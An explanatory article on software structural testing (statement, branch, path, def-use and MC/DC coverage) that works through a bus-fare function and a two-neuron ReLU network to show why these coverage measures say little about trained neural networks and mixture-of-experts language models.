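# Why control-flow, data-flow and predicate testing do not transfer to neural networks and other learned models

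## What structural testing asks of a program, and what a trained model is

Structural testing is a group of methods for judging how thoroughly a set of tests exercises a program. The tester lists the parts of the code and measures the share that the tests exercise, called structural coverage. Depending on the method, the parts are statements, branches, whole paths through the program, places where a variable receives or supplies a value, or the comparisons inside a decision. Programmers have measured coverage since the 1960s, and some safety standards require it, including in aviation.

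Control-flow testing follows the order in which statements run, data-flow testing follows values from the statement that stores them to the statement that reads them, and predicate testing examines the true-or-false expressions that pick a branch. All three were developed for programs that people write line by line. Much of today's software instead gets its behaviour from a learning procedure that adjusts a large collection of numbers until the software's answers match a set of examples. Neural networks are the best-known product of this process, and decision trees are an older and simpler one. A tester can run an ordinary coverage tool on the code around such a model and obtain a percentage, but how useful that percentage is depends on what coverage measures in an ordinary program and what a trained model consists of.

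### One function, four paths

A function might compute a bus fare that starts at 10, becomes 5 if the rider is under 12 or a student, and rises by 2 in zone 3.

```
A   price = 10
    if age < 12 or student:
B       price = 5
C   if zone == 3:
D       price = price + 2
E   return price
```

The letters mark blocks. A block, as Rapps and Weyuker (1985), in *Selecting Software Test Data Using Data Flow Information*, define it, is a run of statements that always execute together and in order, with no way in except at the top. A flow graph draws the program as these blocks, joined by the possible jumps between them:

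```
        A: price = 10
           age < 12 or student?
          /                  \
        yes                   no
         |                    |
    B: price = 5              |
          \                  /
           C: zone == 3?
          /                  \
        yes                   no
         |                    |
    D: price = price + 2      |
          \                  /
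           E: return price
```

Two decisions with two exits each give four paths from top to bottom: ABCDE, ABCE, ACDE and ACE.

Statement coverage is the share of statements that at least one test executes. Here, a single test with an eight-year-old in zone 3, who pays 7, executes all of them. Branch coverage is the share of exits from decisions that the tests take. The first test takes only the "yes" exits, which are two of the four, so branch coverage is 50%. A second test, with a 30-year-old non-student in zone 1 who pays 10, brings it to 100%. Path coverage is the share of complete routes through the program that the tests follow, and these two tests follow two of the four.

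Path coverage would be the natural goal if all programs were this small, but each additional if-statement in a row can double the number of paths. McCabe (1976), in *A Complexity Measure*, imagined a 50-line program of 25 consecutive if-statements with as many as 33.5 million paths, and a single loop can make the number infinite. Some paths through the graph are also impossible to run. Pezzè and Young (2007), in *Structural Testing*, give the example of code that first raises any negative number to 0 and then lowers any number above 10 to 10. No input triggers both corrections. A path is feasible if at least one input follows it, and no algorithm can separate feasible from infeasible paths in every program. Frankl and Weyuker (1988), in *An Applicable Family of Data Flow Testing Criteria*, pointed out that some programs have infeasible paths that prevent any set of tests from satisfying most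 path-based criteria. The usual solution is to count only the feasible parts, which leaves the tester to decide which parts are feasible.

McCabe avoided the explosion by testing a small set of paths from which all the others can be derived by arithmetic. Each path is represented as a list of how often it uses each edge of the graph. Adding the lists for ABCE and ACDE and subtracting the list for ACE gives the list for ABCDE, so only three of the four paths are independent. In general, a graph with *n* blocks and *e* edges has *e* − *n* + 2 independent paths, here 6 − 5 + 2 = 3. McCabe showed that this equals the number of decisions plus one. In practice, McCabe preferred to count conditions, the single comparisons inside a decision, because "age < 12 or student" is equivalent to two separate ifs. Counted that way, the fare function has a complexity number of 4. In *Structured Testing*, a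 guide for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Watson and McCabe (1996) required as many tests for each module as its complexity number. Testers call this method basis path testing.

### Following the price

Control flow alone does not capture how one statement affects another. In the fare function, block D adds 2 to a price that may come from A or B, so a test that reaches D by one route is poor evidence about the other.

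Data-flow testing is based on def-use pairs. A def-use pair is a place where a variable gets a value and a place where that value is later read, with some route between them on which nothing overwrites the variable. In *A Survey on Data-Flow Testing*, Su, Wu and colleagues (2017) trace the idea to a 1976 paper by Herman and credit Rapps and Weyuker with all-uses, the criterion that most later work adopted. All-uses requires that, for every def-use pair, some test carries the value from the place where it is set to the place where it is read.

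Blocks A, B and D assign a value to the price, and blocks D and E read it. That makes five pairs: A→D, A→E, B→D, B→E and D→E.

| Rider | Path | Fare | Def-use pairs of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 8, zone 3 | ABCDE | 7 | B→D, D→E |
| Age 30, not a student, zone 1 | ACE | 10 | A→E |
| Age 30, not a student, zone 3 | ACDE | 12 | A→D, D→E |
| Age 8, zone 1 | ABCE | 5 | B→E |

The two tests that covered every branch, shown in the top two rows, exercise three of the five pairs. The bottom two rows also cover every branch and also miss two pairs. Since A→D, A→E, B→D and B→E each lie on a different path, all-uses needs four tests, as many as full path coverage needs in this function. In longer programs all-uses usually needs far fewer tests than path coverage, because it does not require testing combinations of decisions that no variable connects. Age, student and zone also have def-use pairs,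 from the function's entry to the decisions that read them, but any tests that cover every branch already cover those pairs.

Suppose the programmer had written the zone surcharge as `price * 1.4`. The child in zone 3 still pays 7 and the adult in zone 1 still pays 10, so both tests pass with full branch coverage. But an adult in zone 3 pays 14 instead of 12. All-uses testing requires a test of this case because it must cover the pair A→D. Basis path testing might miss it, since any three of the four paths form a valid basis and the tester might leave out this one.

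Rapps and Weyuker made the same point with a square-root program in which two statements were in the wrong order. Their example set of paths took every branch, but the program left its loop before reading the wrong value. All-uses requires another pass through the loop, in which the next calculation uses that value. Whether such cases are common enough to justify the extra work is an empirical question. Su and colleagues cite several studies, most of them from the 1990s, in which data-flow criteria found more faults than statement or branch coverage did. But their own small example, a function that raises one integer to the power of another, shows how much there is to test. It has 8 branches and 20 def-use pairs, at least one of which is impossible to exercise.

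Predicate testing examines the individual conditions within a decision. A tester can take both exits from block A without ever trying a student, so condition coverage requires each condition to come out both true and false. One stricter version, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires tests in which changing one condition alone changes the decision. Another requires values on the boundary, such as a rider aged exactly 12, which would reveal the error if a programmer had mistakenly written `age <= 12`.

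### What testers use coverage for

The most modest use of coverage is to find code that no test has run. If a coverage report shows block D at zero, no test has checked the zone surcharge. Coverage also helps testers choose further tests, which Pezzè and Young think is the most valuable use of structural measures. They advise testers to derive tests from the specification first and then use the gaps in coverage to decide what to add. Coverage can also serve as a stopping rule, since a manager can set a target before testing begins and see when the team has reached it. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997) formally defines a coverage criterion as a function that takes a program, its specification and a set of tests, and returns either a yes or no or a degree between 0 and 1.

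Full coverage does not prove a program correct in any of these uses. If the operator had promised free travel to riders over 65 and the programmer forgot it, no block or branch would correspond to the missing rule, and all four tests would pass. Watson and McCabe call such errors of omission the characteristic weakness of any method that starts from the code. Zhu and colleagues conceded that the exact relationship between a criterion and the reliability of software that meets it "remains unclear".

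Rapps and Weyuker stated the condition under which path testing would work perfectly. The paths sort all possible inputs into classes, one class per path, and one test can stand for its whole class if the program is right on every member or wrong on every member. Real programs only approximate this condition, and they do so because of how people write code. A programmer who sees that children and adults pay different fares writes an "if" at that point, so the branches of the program tend to follow the distinctions in the problem. In the fare function the match is complete, since each path has its own fare (5, 7, 10 or 12). A tester can therefore learn a good deal about the results for thousands of possible riders from four well-chosen tests. The assumption that branches follow the problem's distinctions needs checking when the code was not written case by case.

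### A model in place of the rule

If the operator lost the fare rule and had only a file of old tickets, each listing the rider's age, student status, zone and price, a developer could train a neural network to reproduce the prices.

A neural network consists of many small units called neurons. Each neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and adds one more number, the bias. A ReLU neuron outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise:

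output = max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*)

A neuron with a weight of −1 on age, weights of 0 on everything else and a bias of 12 computes max(0, 12 − age). It outputs 4 for an eight-year-old and 0 for anyone aged 12 or over. Neurons are arranged in layers. The inputs feed the first layer, each layer's outputs feed the next, and the last layer produces the answer, such as a price or a score for each of several categories. The network's learned numbers are its weights and biases. A fare model might need a few dozen of these numbers, while large language models have billions.

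Training sets these numbers. It starts from random weights, runs some of the tickets through the network and measures how far the outputs are from the recorded prices. It then works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the error, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats the process many thousands of times. Nobody enters the 12 by hand, and the finished network is unlikely to contain a neuron as simple as the one above. More probably, several neurons, with weights such as −0.83 or 0.27, jointly produce a drop in price somewhere around the twelfth birthday.

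People still write the inference code, which loads the learned numbers and uses them to compute the output. Developers can often reuse this code unchanged for another network with the same arrangement of layers. The learned numbers determine whether the network prices bus tickets or estimates house prices. In *Machine Learning Testing*, a survey of 144 papers, Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) explain that testers of conventional software look for bugs in the code, while a bug in a learned system may also be in the data. If the training data came from clerks who regularly overcharged students, training would reproduce the overcharge, and a reviewer could read every line of the inference code without finding a fault.

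A decision tree is a learned model with a different structure. It consists of a series of threshold questions, such as whether the age is below 11.5, whether the rider is a student, and whether the zone is above 2.5. Each answer leads to another question or to a leaf, which holds the output. The learning procedure sets the questions, their order, the thresholds and the leaf values. A threshold of 11.5 is typical when ages are recorded in whole years, since many procedures split halfway between neighbouring values. A tree that tests age, then student status, then zone needs six leaves to reproduce the fares, and a person can read it.

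The standard check on either kind of model ignores its structure. The developer sets aside some of the examples before training, then runs the trained model on them and calculates the share it gets right, called the held-out accuracy. For *m* examples with inputs *x*ᵢ and right answers *y*ᵢ, and a model *h*, this is the number of cases in which *h*(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ, divided by *m*. It estimates how often the model will be right on future inputs of the same kind, though Zhang and colleagues warn that the examples usually fail to represent future data fully. The average can also hide errors on a rare group. If one ticket in 500 goes to a student in zone 3, a model can misprice every one of those tickets and still score 99.8%. Coverage counts block D of the fare function the same whether half the riders reach it or one in a million, which is a good reason to want a structural measure for models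 too. The survey's comparison of the two kinds of testing lists coverage and mutation score (the share of deliberately planted faults that the tests detect) as the adequacy criteria for conventional software, and lists those for machine learning as "unknown".

### Knowing the right answer

In every fare test above, the tester knew from the fare rule what the rider should pay. A source of the right output for an input, such as the fare rule, is called a test oracle. Rapps and Weyuker assume in their opening paragraph that an oracle exists. That is often reasonable for code written to a specification, but finding an oracle is often the main difficulty in testing a trained model. Developers train a network to recognise pedestrians in photographs because nobody can write down a rule for doing it. Without a rule to check the network's answers against, people have to label the examples by hand.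 Zhang and colleagues report that companies usually buy labels from outside firms, which can be expensive. A method that fills gaps in a coverage report by generating thousands of new inputs therefore leaves the tester with thousands of inputs whose right outputs are unknown.

A tester can get an oracle with little effort by taking an input with a known label and changing it so slightly that the correct label stays the same. If the model's answer changes, the tester has found an error, and the altered input is called an adversarial example. A common example is an image with pixel changes too small for a person to notice. Zhang and colleagues give the corresponding requirement, local robustness. A model *h* is robust at an input *x* if *h*(*x*′) = *h*(*x*) for every *x*′ within a distance δ of *x*, where the distance may be, for example, the largest change to any single input number. A changed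 answer proves an error only if δ is small enough that the correct answer is the same for every such *x*′. Even a small change can fail this condition, since adding one day to a rider's age on the eve of a twelfth birthday correctly doubles the fare from 5 to 10.

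## Drawing the flow graph of a neural network and covering it

A tester applying control-flow testing to a neural network must first decide which graph to draw. One option is the flow graph of the inference code. The other is the ReLU graph, which treats every ReLU neuron as an if-else that checks whether its total input is positive. The same tests on the same network can get very different coverage scores on the two graphs.

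### The graph of the inference code

For a network of ReLU neurons in layers, the core of the inference code can be this short:

```
values = inputs
for each layer of ReLU neurons:
    outputs = empty list
    for each neuron in the layer:
        total = the neuron's bias
        for each value in values:
            total = total + weight * value
        append max(0, total) to outputs
    values = outputs
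return the weighted sum of values
```

The only decisions are the three loop headers, each of which either starts another round or leaves the loop. The architecture, meaning the number of layers and the number of neurons in each, fixes how many rounds each loop runs, so every input follows the same path. A single test therefore executes every statement, takes both branches of every decision and covers the only feasible path. McCabe's complexity number for this code is 4, one more than the number of decisions, whatever the network's size. Basis path testing calls for that many tests, but all four would follow the same path.

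A developer might write `if total > 0` in place of the `max`. That adds one decision to the graph, which all the neurons share because the same line runs for each of them. A single input will usually take both branches, since in most networks any input turns some neurons on and leaves others off.

Changing the weights does not change the listing. A trained network, one with random weights and one whose weights are all zero have the same flow graph if they have the same architecture. Any input takes the same path through all three, so their coverage reports would be identical.

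In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) compared code coverage with neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold. They tested 15 networks, three for each of five tasks: reading handwritten digits, naming objects in photographs, steering a car, and detecting malicious PDF files and Android apps. Ten randomly picked inputs executed every line of the Python code for every network, and a single input was enough for most of them. The same ten inputs gave neuron coverage of only 0.3% to 33.1%. Pei and colleagues concluded that neuron coverage is a much better measure of how thorough a set of tests is. Their results show that line coverage reaches its maximum within the first few tests. They are weaker evidence for neuron coverage, because a measure can be far below its maximum and still be unrelated to whether the network's answers are right.

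Others have reached the same conclusion about code coverage by considering how networks work. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, wrote that the flow of control in a network is not enough to represent what it learned in training. Sekhon and Fleming (2019), in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, went further, saying that code coverage and branch coverage cannot be applied to neural networks. Their claim is slightly too strong, since any coverage tool will run on the inference code and report 100%, but it would report the same figure if the weights were random.

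Coverage is still worth measuring in the code around the network. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2018), in *On Testing Machine Learning Programs*, describe the "dead experimental code paths" that developers leave behind after trying out ideas in production code. These paths can run in unforeseen situations and produce unexpected results. A coverage report lists them as lines that no test has executed. The code that converts a rider's date of birth to an age for a fare network is also ordinary code, with branches that a programmer wrote for a reason.

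### A branch for every neuron

The ReLU graph seems more promising, because the learned numbers decide which way each branch goes. A network small enough to work through by hand takes two inputs, *x* and *y*, each between 0 and 1, and approves or rejects an application. It has two ReLU neurons, *h*₁ and *h*₂, and a score *z*:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x* + *y* − 1)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x* − *y*)

*z* = *h*₁ + *v* · *h*₂

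The network approves if *z* exceeds 0.3. Suppose the right rule is this formula with *v* = 1, but training produced *v* = 0.6. The formula with *v* = 1 can then serve as the test oracle.

```
        a = x + y - 1;   a > 0?
          /                \
        yes                 no
      h1 = a              h1 = 0
          \                /
        b = x - y;   b > 0?
          /                \
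        yes                 no
      h2 = b              h2 = 0
          \                /
        z = h1 + v*h2;   z > 0.3?
          /                \
        yes                 no
      approve             reject
```

Three decisions give six exits and eight paths. The input (0.9, 0.5) turns both neurons on and gets an approval, which covers all the "yes" exits. The input (0.1, 0.5) turns both neurons off and gets a rejection, which covers all the "no" exits. These two tests reach full branch coverage, and the learned network gives the correct output for both.

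Full path coverage needs seven tests. The eighth path, with both neurons off and an approval at the end, is infeasible because the score is then 0.

| Input (*x*, *y*) | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Score with *v* = 1 | Score with *v* = 0.6 | Answer of both networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | reject |
| (0.6, 0.9) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | approve |
| (0.5, 0.6) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | reject |
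| (0.8, 0.1) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.42 | approve |
| (0.4, 0.3) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.06 | reject |
| (0.9, 0.5) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.64 | approve |
| (0.6, 0.5) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.16 | reject |

The seven tests give full path coverage of the learned network, and it passes all of them. But it wrongly rejects 7.5% of all possible inputs, including (0.6, 0.2), which it scores as 0.24 instead of 0.4.

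The 7.5% is an area inside the unit square, and it has two parts. Where only *h*₂ is on, the right score is *x* − *y* and the learned score is 0.6(*x* − *y*). The right rule approves when *x* − *y* exceeds 0.3, while the learned network approves only when it exceeds 0.5. For any number *c* between 0 and 1, the points with *x* + *y* ≤ 1 and *x* − *y* > *c* form a triangle of area (1 − *c*)²/4. The inputs that the network gets wrong lie in the triangle for 0.3 but outside the triangle for 0.5:

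0.7²/4 − 0.5²/4 = 0.1225 − 0.0625 = 0.06

Where both neurons are on, the right score simplifies to 2*x* − 1, so the right rule approves when *x* exceeds 0.65. The learned score is 1.6*x* + 0.4*y* − 1, so the learned network approves only when 4*x* + *y* exceeds 3.25. The inputs between these two borders form a triangle with corners at (0.65, 0.35), (0.65, 0.65) and (0.75, 0.25). Its vertical side is 0.3 long and the opposite corner is 0.1 away, so its area is ½ × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.015. Where *h*₂ is off, *v* has no effect and the two networks agree. The total is 0.06 + 0.015 = 0.075.

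Other tests of the same paths could have revealed the fault. All the wrong answers occur on the two paths that turn *h*₂ on and end in a rejection. The learned network is wrong on 32% of the inputs that follow the path with *h*₁ off and on 40% of those that follow the path with *h*₁ on. Neither path meets Rapps and Weyuker's condition for perfect path testing, which requires a program to be right on every input that follows a path or wrong on every one.

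A tester who picked one random input for each of the seven paths would find a wrong answer with probability 1 − 0.68 × 0.60, or about 59%. With seven random points from the whole square, the probability would be 1 − 0.925⁷, or about 42%. Choosing inputs by path therefore helps somewhat in this network. But testing all seven paths gives a coverage score of 100% whether or not it finds a wrong answer, because the score depends only on which way each comparison went, not on the sizes of the weights behind it.

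The flow graph is the same for every value of *v*, but the weights affect which paths through it are feasible. If training had set *v* to 0.3 or less, no input could lead to approval with *h*₁ off, and only six paths would be feasible.

### How the number of paths grows

Seven tests are easy to write, but each additional neuron doubles the number of paths in the drawing. An activation pattern lists which ReLU neurons are on or off for a given input. A path through the ReLU graph is an activation pattern followed by the final decision. With *n* neurons there are 2ⁿ conceivable patterns, and path coverage depends on how many of them some input can produce.

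For one layer of neurons and two inputs, geometry gives the answer. Each neuron switches on along a straight line in the plane of inputs, and the lines cut the plane into regions with one pattern each. A new line can cross each earlier line once. The twentieth line can therefore cross 19 others, which divide it into 20 pieces, and each piece splits one existing region in two. Starting from one region and adding 1, then 2, and so on up to 20 gives 211 regions. In general, *n* neurons in one layer on *d* inputs have at most

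C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *d*)

activation patterns, where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* things out of *n*. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, credit the formula to a 1975 result by Zaslavsky. Lines in general position reach this maximum, which means that slightly moving them would not change the count.

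| Number of inputs | Most patterns with 20 neurons in one layer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 21 |
| 2 | 211 |
| 5 | 21,700 |
| 10 | 616,666 |
| 20 or more | 1,048,576 |

With few inputs, nearly all the paths in the flow graph are infeasible. Once there are as many inputs as neurons, every combination of active and inactive neurons can occur. An image of 28 by 28 pixels gives a network 784 inputs, so a first layer of 100 neurons could have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 1.3 × 10³⁰.

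In deeper networks the lines bend. A neuron in the second layer receives the outputs of the first, so its border changes direction wherever it meets the border of a first-layer neuron. Serra and colleagues draw a network with two inputs and three layers of two neurons, whose plane of inputs has 20 regions out of a conceivable 2⁶ = 64. They also proved an upper limit for networks with *L* layers of sizes *n*₁ to *n*_L and *n*₀ inputs. It is the sum, over all allowed lists of whole numbers *j*₁ to *j*_L, of the products

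C(*n*₁, *j*₁) × C(*n*₂, *j*₂) × … × C(*n*_L, *j*_L)

A list is allowed if no *j* is negative and each *j*ₗ is at most *n*₀, at most *n*ₗ, and at most *n*ₖ − *j*ₖ for every earlier layer *k*. The last restriction applies because, in a region where many of a layer's neurons are off, that layer passes on fewer independent numbers, so later layers can cut the region in fewer ways. For three layers of two neurons on two inputs, the limit is 30. An earlier bound, which multiplies one sum per layer, gives 64 and so rules nothing out.

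Trained networks usually have far fewer regions than such limits allow. In *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*, Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026) trained a network with two inputs and five layers of 25 neurons to imitate a hilly mathematical surface, and counted 5,718 regions. The number of conceivable patterns is 2¹²⁵, about 4 × 10³⁷. A single layer of 125 neurons on two inputs could have at most 7,876 regions, so in this case using five layers did not raise the count above what one layer could reach. *The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition Graph* (2025) reports similar gaps. For layers of 128 neurons, going from two layers to four raised the estimated number of regions from about 4,400 to about 7,100, while the theoretical limit rose from 66 million to 4.4 × 10¹⁵.

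Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, gave a reason to expect this. They proved that for random weights, under mild conditions, the average number of activation patterns per unit of input volume is at most (*T* · *N*)^d / *d*!, where *N* is the total number of neurons, *d* is the number of inputs and *T* is a constant. The bound holds when the network has at least as many neurons as inputs, and it does not include depth.

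They then trained networks on images of handwritten digits and counted the regions in flat two-dimensional slices through the space of images. The count started near *N*²/2, dipped slightly during training and then recovered. It stayed similar even when the networks had to memorise random data. The number of paths in such a slice is therefore about the same before and after training, which makes it a poor guide to what the network learned.

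These modest counts come from networks with two inputs or from two-dimensional slices. Someone testing an image classifier has little reason to expect counts this small, because the exponent *d* in the formula would be in the hundreds or thousands.

Even the denominator of a path coverage score, the total number of feasible paths, is hard to compute. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* that counting a network's linear regions exactly is intractable even with one hidden layer, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. With two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether a network has more than one region is hard.

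A tester can check whether any single path through a ReLU network is feasible, which no general method can do for ordinary programs. Once the tester fixes a complete activation pattern, every neuron's total is a weighted sum of the inputs. An input fits the pattern if it satisfies a set of linear inequalities, and a computer can quickly determine whether such an input exists. However, the tester cannot in practice list all the paths.

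### Branches that current models do have

The ReLU graph also requires neurons that switch cleanly between on and off, but many language models use smoother functions. The research models in *ExpertMuon-Compass* (2026) use GELU, which resembles ReLU but bends gradually, so there is no point at which a tester could draw a branch. These models are transformers, the usual architecture for language models, in which a step called attention blends information from earlier parts of the text. To count a transformer's regions, *Geometric Capacity of Transformers* (2026) treats that blending as an all-or-nothing choice.

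Many recent language models do contain branches that depend on the input. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of its layers with a set of smaller networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard design. A router multiplies the token's internal representation by a table of learned weights to give each expert a score. The *k* experts with the highest scores run, and the layer adds their outputs in proportions that depend on the scores. The layer skips the other experts for that token, much as a program skips the untaken side of an if-else.

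*ExpertMuon-Compass* includes a small multilingual model with six layers, each of which has 64 experts and runs two per token. Each layer has 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016 possible pairs of experts, so one token can take about 6.7 × 10¹⁹ routes through all six layers, and larger models have many more.

| Experts per layer | Experts run per token | Possible combinations per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 120 |
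| 64 | 2 | 2,016 |
| 64 | 8 | 4,426,165,368 |
| 384 | 8 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁶ |

*DeepSeekMoE* (2024) uses the figures for 2 of 16 and 8 of 64 to argue for many small experts, which let a model combine its knowledge more flexibly. The bottom row is the arrangement in Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, according to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026). Having so many possible combinations allows this flexibility, but it also makes covering them all infeasible.

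Covering every expert at least once is a realistic goal, comparable to statement coverage. In the 64-expert model, 32 tokens could in principle cover every expert in one layer. Training also helps, because after each step the procedure in *ExpertMuon-Compass* raises the selection score of every expert that received less than its equal share of tokens and lowers the score of those that received more. A large and varied set of texts should therefore reach nearly all the experts.

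A narrow set of texts may not reach every expert. *MoE-Spec* (2026) recorded the routing in OLMoE-1B-7B, which has 64 experts per layer. On code-writing tasks the eight busiest experts accounted for over 90% of the routing probability, while on summarisation 24 experts were needed to reach 90%. If most experts had hardly run, a tester could conclude that the suite lacks some kinds of text. Finding such gaps is the use of coverage that Pezzè and Young value most. An expert that no text ever reaches might also be a sign of a fault in training or in loading the weights.

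Running an expert once is weak evidence about what it does, because an expert is itself a network with many neurons and a single token tests it on only one input. Covering one expert also does not cover a domain, because experts do not correspond neatly to subjects. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) located the neurons that matter most for particular domains and found that each domain's neurons were concentrated in a minority of the experts but spread over several.

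The router can also choose badly. Yoon and colleagues tested this in four open models by rerunning single tokens through other combinations of experts. Their main experiment used Qwen3-30B-A3B's correct solutions to hard mathematics problems. This model runs 8 of 128 experts per layer. For each token, they compared the router's choice in the last layer with 32 other sets of eight experts and measured the probability each gave to the solution's next token. The choice hardly mattered on the easiest tokens. On the hardest 7%, the router's choice gave the correct next token an average probability of 40.2%, compared with 60.6% for the best alternative.

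Some of that gap is due to picking the best of 33 routes after the fact. But the router's choice was the best on only 0.8% of the hard tokens, while a random pick would be the best about 3% of the time. Yoon and colleagues trace the problem to training, which measures the error of only the route that ran, not of the alternatives. The equivalent in an ordinary program is an if-statement with a wrong condition and working code in both branches. Expert coverage would count both branches as exercised and would not reveal the mistake.

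Early exit is a simpler kind of branch. Some networks have an additional output after one or more of the middle layers, and stop there if the answer already looks certain enough. A network with three such exits and a final output has four paths, which a tester can easily cover. This is worthwhile because each exit uses a different amount of computation, and on a suite of easy inputs the network might stop at the first exit every time and never run the later layers. Full coverage would show that every exit works on at least one input, but not whether the network stops too early on difficult inputs, which depends on how well its measure of certainty matches its actual accuracy.

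Language models also have a loop whose length depends on the data. The inference code runs the network on the text so far, picks the next token, adds it to the text and repeats until the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit. A tester should cover both exits. A suite of short questions may never reach the limit, so it would not test how the surrounding software handles an answer cut off mid-sentence. Covering every path through the loop is infeasible, since each round in a mixture-of-experts model multiplies the number of routes. Many systems also pick tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can take a different route on every run unless the tester fixes the random numbers.

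## Tracing values from definition to use in a neural network

Covering every path through a network is infeasible, so a tester might turn to data-flow testing, which requires covering only def-use pairs. The tester lists where variables get values (definitions) and where the program reads them (uses), pairs them up, and finds inputs that exercise each pair.

Rapps and Weyuker distinguish two kinds of use. A computation use feeds a calculation or an output and counts once. A predicate use helps pick a branch and counts once for each exit from the decision, so the tests must cover both branches that the value can lead to.

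The method targets three kinds of fault. A program may overwrite a value before reading it. If the fare function added the zone surcharge before applying the child discount, `price = 5` would overwrite the surcharge, and a child in zone 3 would pay 5 instead of 7. A program may also read a stale value because some route skips the update, or read a variable that it never set. The lists alone can expose some of these faults before any test runs. *Data Flow Coverage 1* (Anderson, 2014) notes that this kind of analysis began in compilers, where it can check that a program defines its variables before using them.

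### Sixteen pairs and two tests

The example network, with its ReLU neurons written as if-else statements and its learned weight of 0.6, looks like this:

```
1   a = x + y - 1
2   if a > 0:
3       h1 = a
    else:
4       h1 = 0
5   b = x - y
6   if b > 0:
7       h2 = b
    else:
8       h2 = 0
9   z = h1 + 0.6 * h2
10  if z > 0.3:  approve
    else:        reject
```

It has 16 def-use pairs. The last two columns of the table show which of them the two branch-covering tests exercise.

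| Definition | Uses | (0.9, 0.5) | (0.1, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*, on entry | line 1, line 5 | both | both |
| *y*, on entry | line 1, line 5 | both | both |
| *a*, line 1 | line 2 "yes", line 2 "no", line 3 | line 2 "yes", line 3 | line 2 "no" |
| *h*₁, line 3 | line 9 | line 9 | none |
| *h*₁, line 4 | line 9 | none | line 9 |
| *b*, line 5 | line 6 "yes", line 6 "no", line 7 | line 6 "yes", line 7 | line 6 "no" |
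| *h*₂, line 7 | line 9 | line 9 | none |
| *h*₂, line 8 | line 9 | none | line 9 |
| *z*, line 9 | line 10 "yes", line 10 "no" | line 10 "yes" | line 10 "no" |

The input (0.9, 0.5) exercises 11 pairs, and (0.1, 0.5) exercises the other five. If the code loaded the weight into a variable instead of using a constant, there would be a seventeenth pair, which every input would exercise.

All-uses coverage is therefore 100%, and the network has passed both tests despite its wrong weight. The first test runs the faulty multiplication, and line 9 computes a score of 0.64 instead of 0.8. Line 10 then reads that score, but the answer is the same because both numbers exceed 0.3. A tester who knew the right value of *z* would have caught the fault, but for most networks nobody knows what the intermediate values should be.

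Two tests that covered every branch of the fare function missed two definition-use pairs. The zone decision determines whether block D or block E reads the price next, so a tester has to combine each definition of the price with each block that reads it.

Line 9 reads *h*₁ whichever branch sets it, so no decision in the network determines whether the value is used. In larger networks of this form, every neuron in the next layer likewise reads each output, even when it is zero. A test that takes a branch therefore exercises all the definition-use pairs that start there, and any tests that cover every branch also satisfy all-uses.

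### One write and many reads

Without explicit branches, one test covers every def-use pair. If each of the 100 neurons in a layer reads all 784 pixels of an image, the layer has 78,400 pairs between a pixel and a neuron. Any image exercises all of them, even a black one whose pixels are all zero. They would also count as exercised if every weight were zero, because def-use coverage records whether a neuron read a value, regardless of how much the value affected the neuron's output.

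During a run, a neural network writes each value once and never changes it. ONNX, a file format for exchanging trained models, formally requires this. In its specification, "definition" and "use" mean much the same as they do in data-flow testing. Every value name must have a unique definition, apart from default values for inputs, and each operation must come after the ones it depends on, which rules out cycles. The model must also behave as a stateless function, so repeating an input gives the same output unless the model deliberately uses random numbers.

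Because of these rules, data-flow testing can find few errors in the model itself. In a valid file, no operation overwrites a value before it is used or reads one that has not been produced, and a checking program can confirm this without running any tests. The software that runs the model can still make these errors. For example, it may reuse memory before the value stored there has been used.

### Counting the routes between a definition and a use

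Rapps and Weyuker also defined a stricter criterion, all-du-paths. All-uses requires tests to cover only one route from a definition to a use, while all-du-paths requires them to cover every route that does not repeat a loop. In the example network, each definition of *h*₁ has two routes to line 9, one through line 7 and one through line 8. Covering these routes takes four tests, one for each combination of active and inactive neurons. The inputs (0.9, 0.5), (0.8, 0.1), (0.6, 0.9) and (0.1, 0.5) cover them all, and the faulty network gives the correct output for all four.

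When *n* ReLU neurons are written one after another, each definition of the first output passes through *n* − 1 later if-else statements before it reaches the sum. Each definition therefore has 2ⁿ⁻¹ routes to the sum, which is 524,288 for 20 neurons and about 6.3 × 10²⁹ for 100. Many of these routes are infeasible when the network has few inputs, but the tester would have to work out which ones.

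If the programmer instead writes `h1 = max(0, a)` and the computer has an instruction that returns the larger of two numbers without branching, each output has one definition and one route to the sum. Moving the if-else into a separate function has a similar effect for a tool that analyses one function at a time. The three versions produce identical answers from identical weights, so the number of routes that tests must cover, which ranges from one to 10²⁹, reflects how the code is written.

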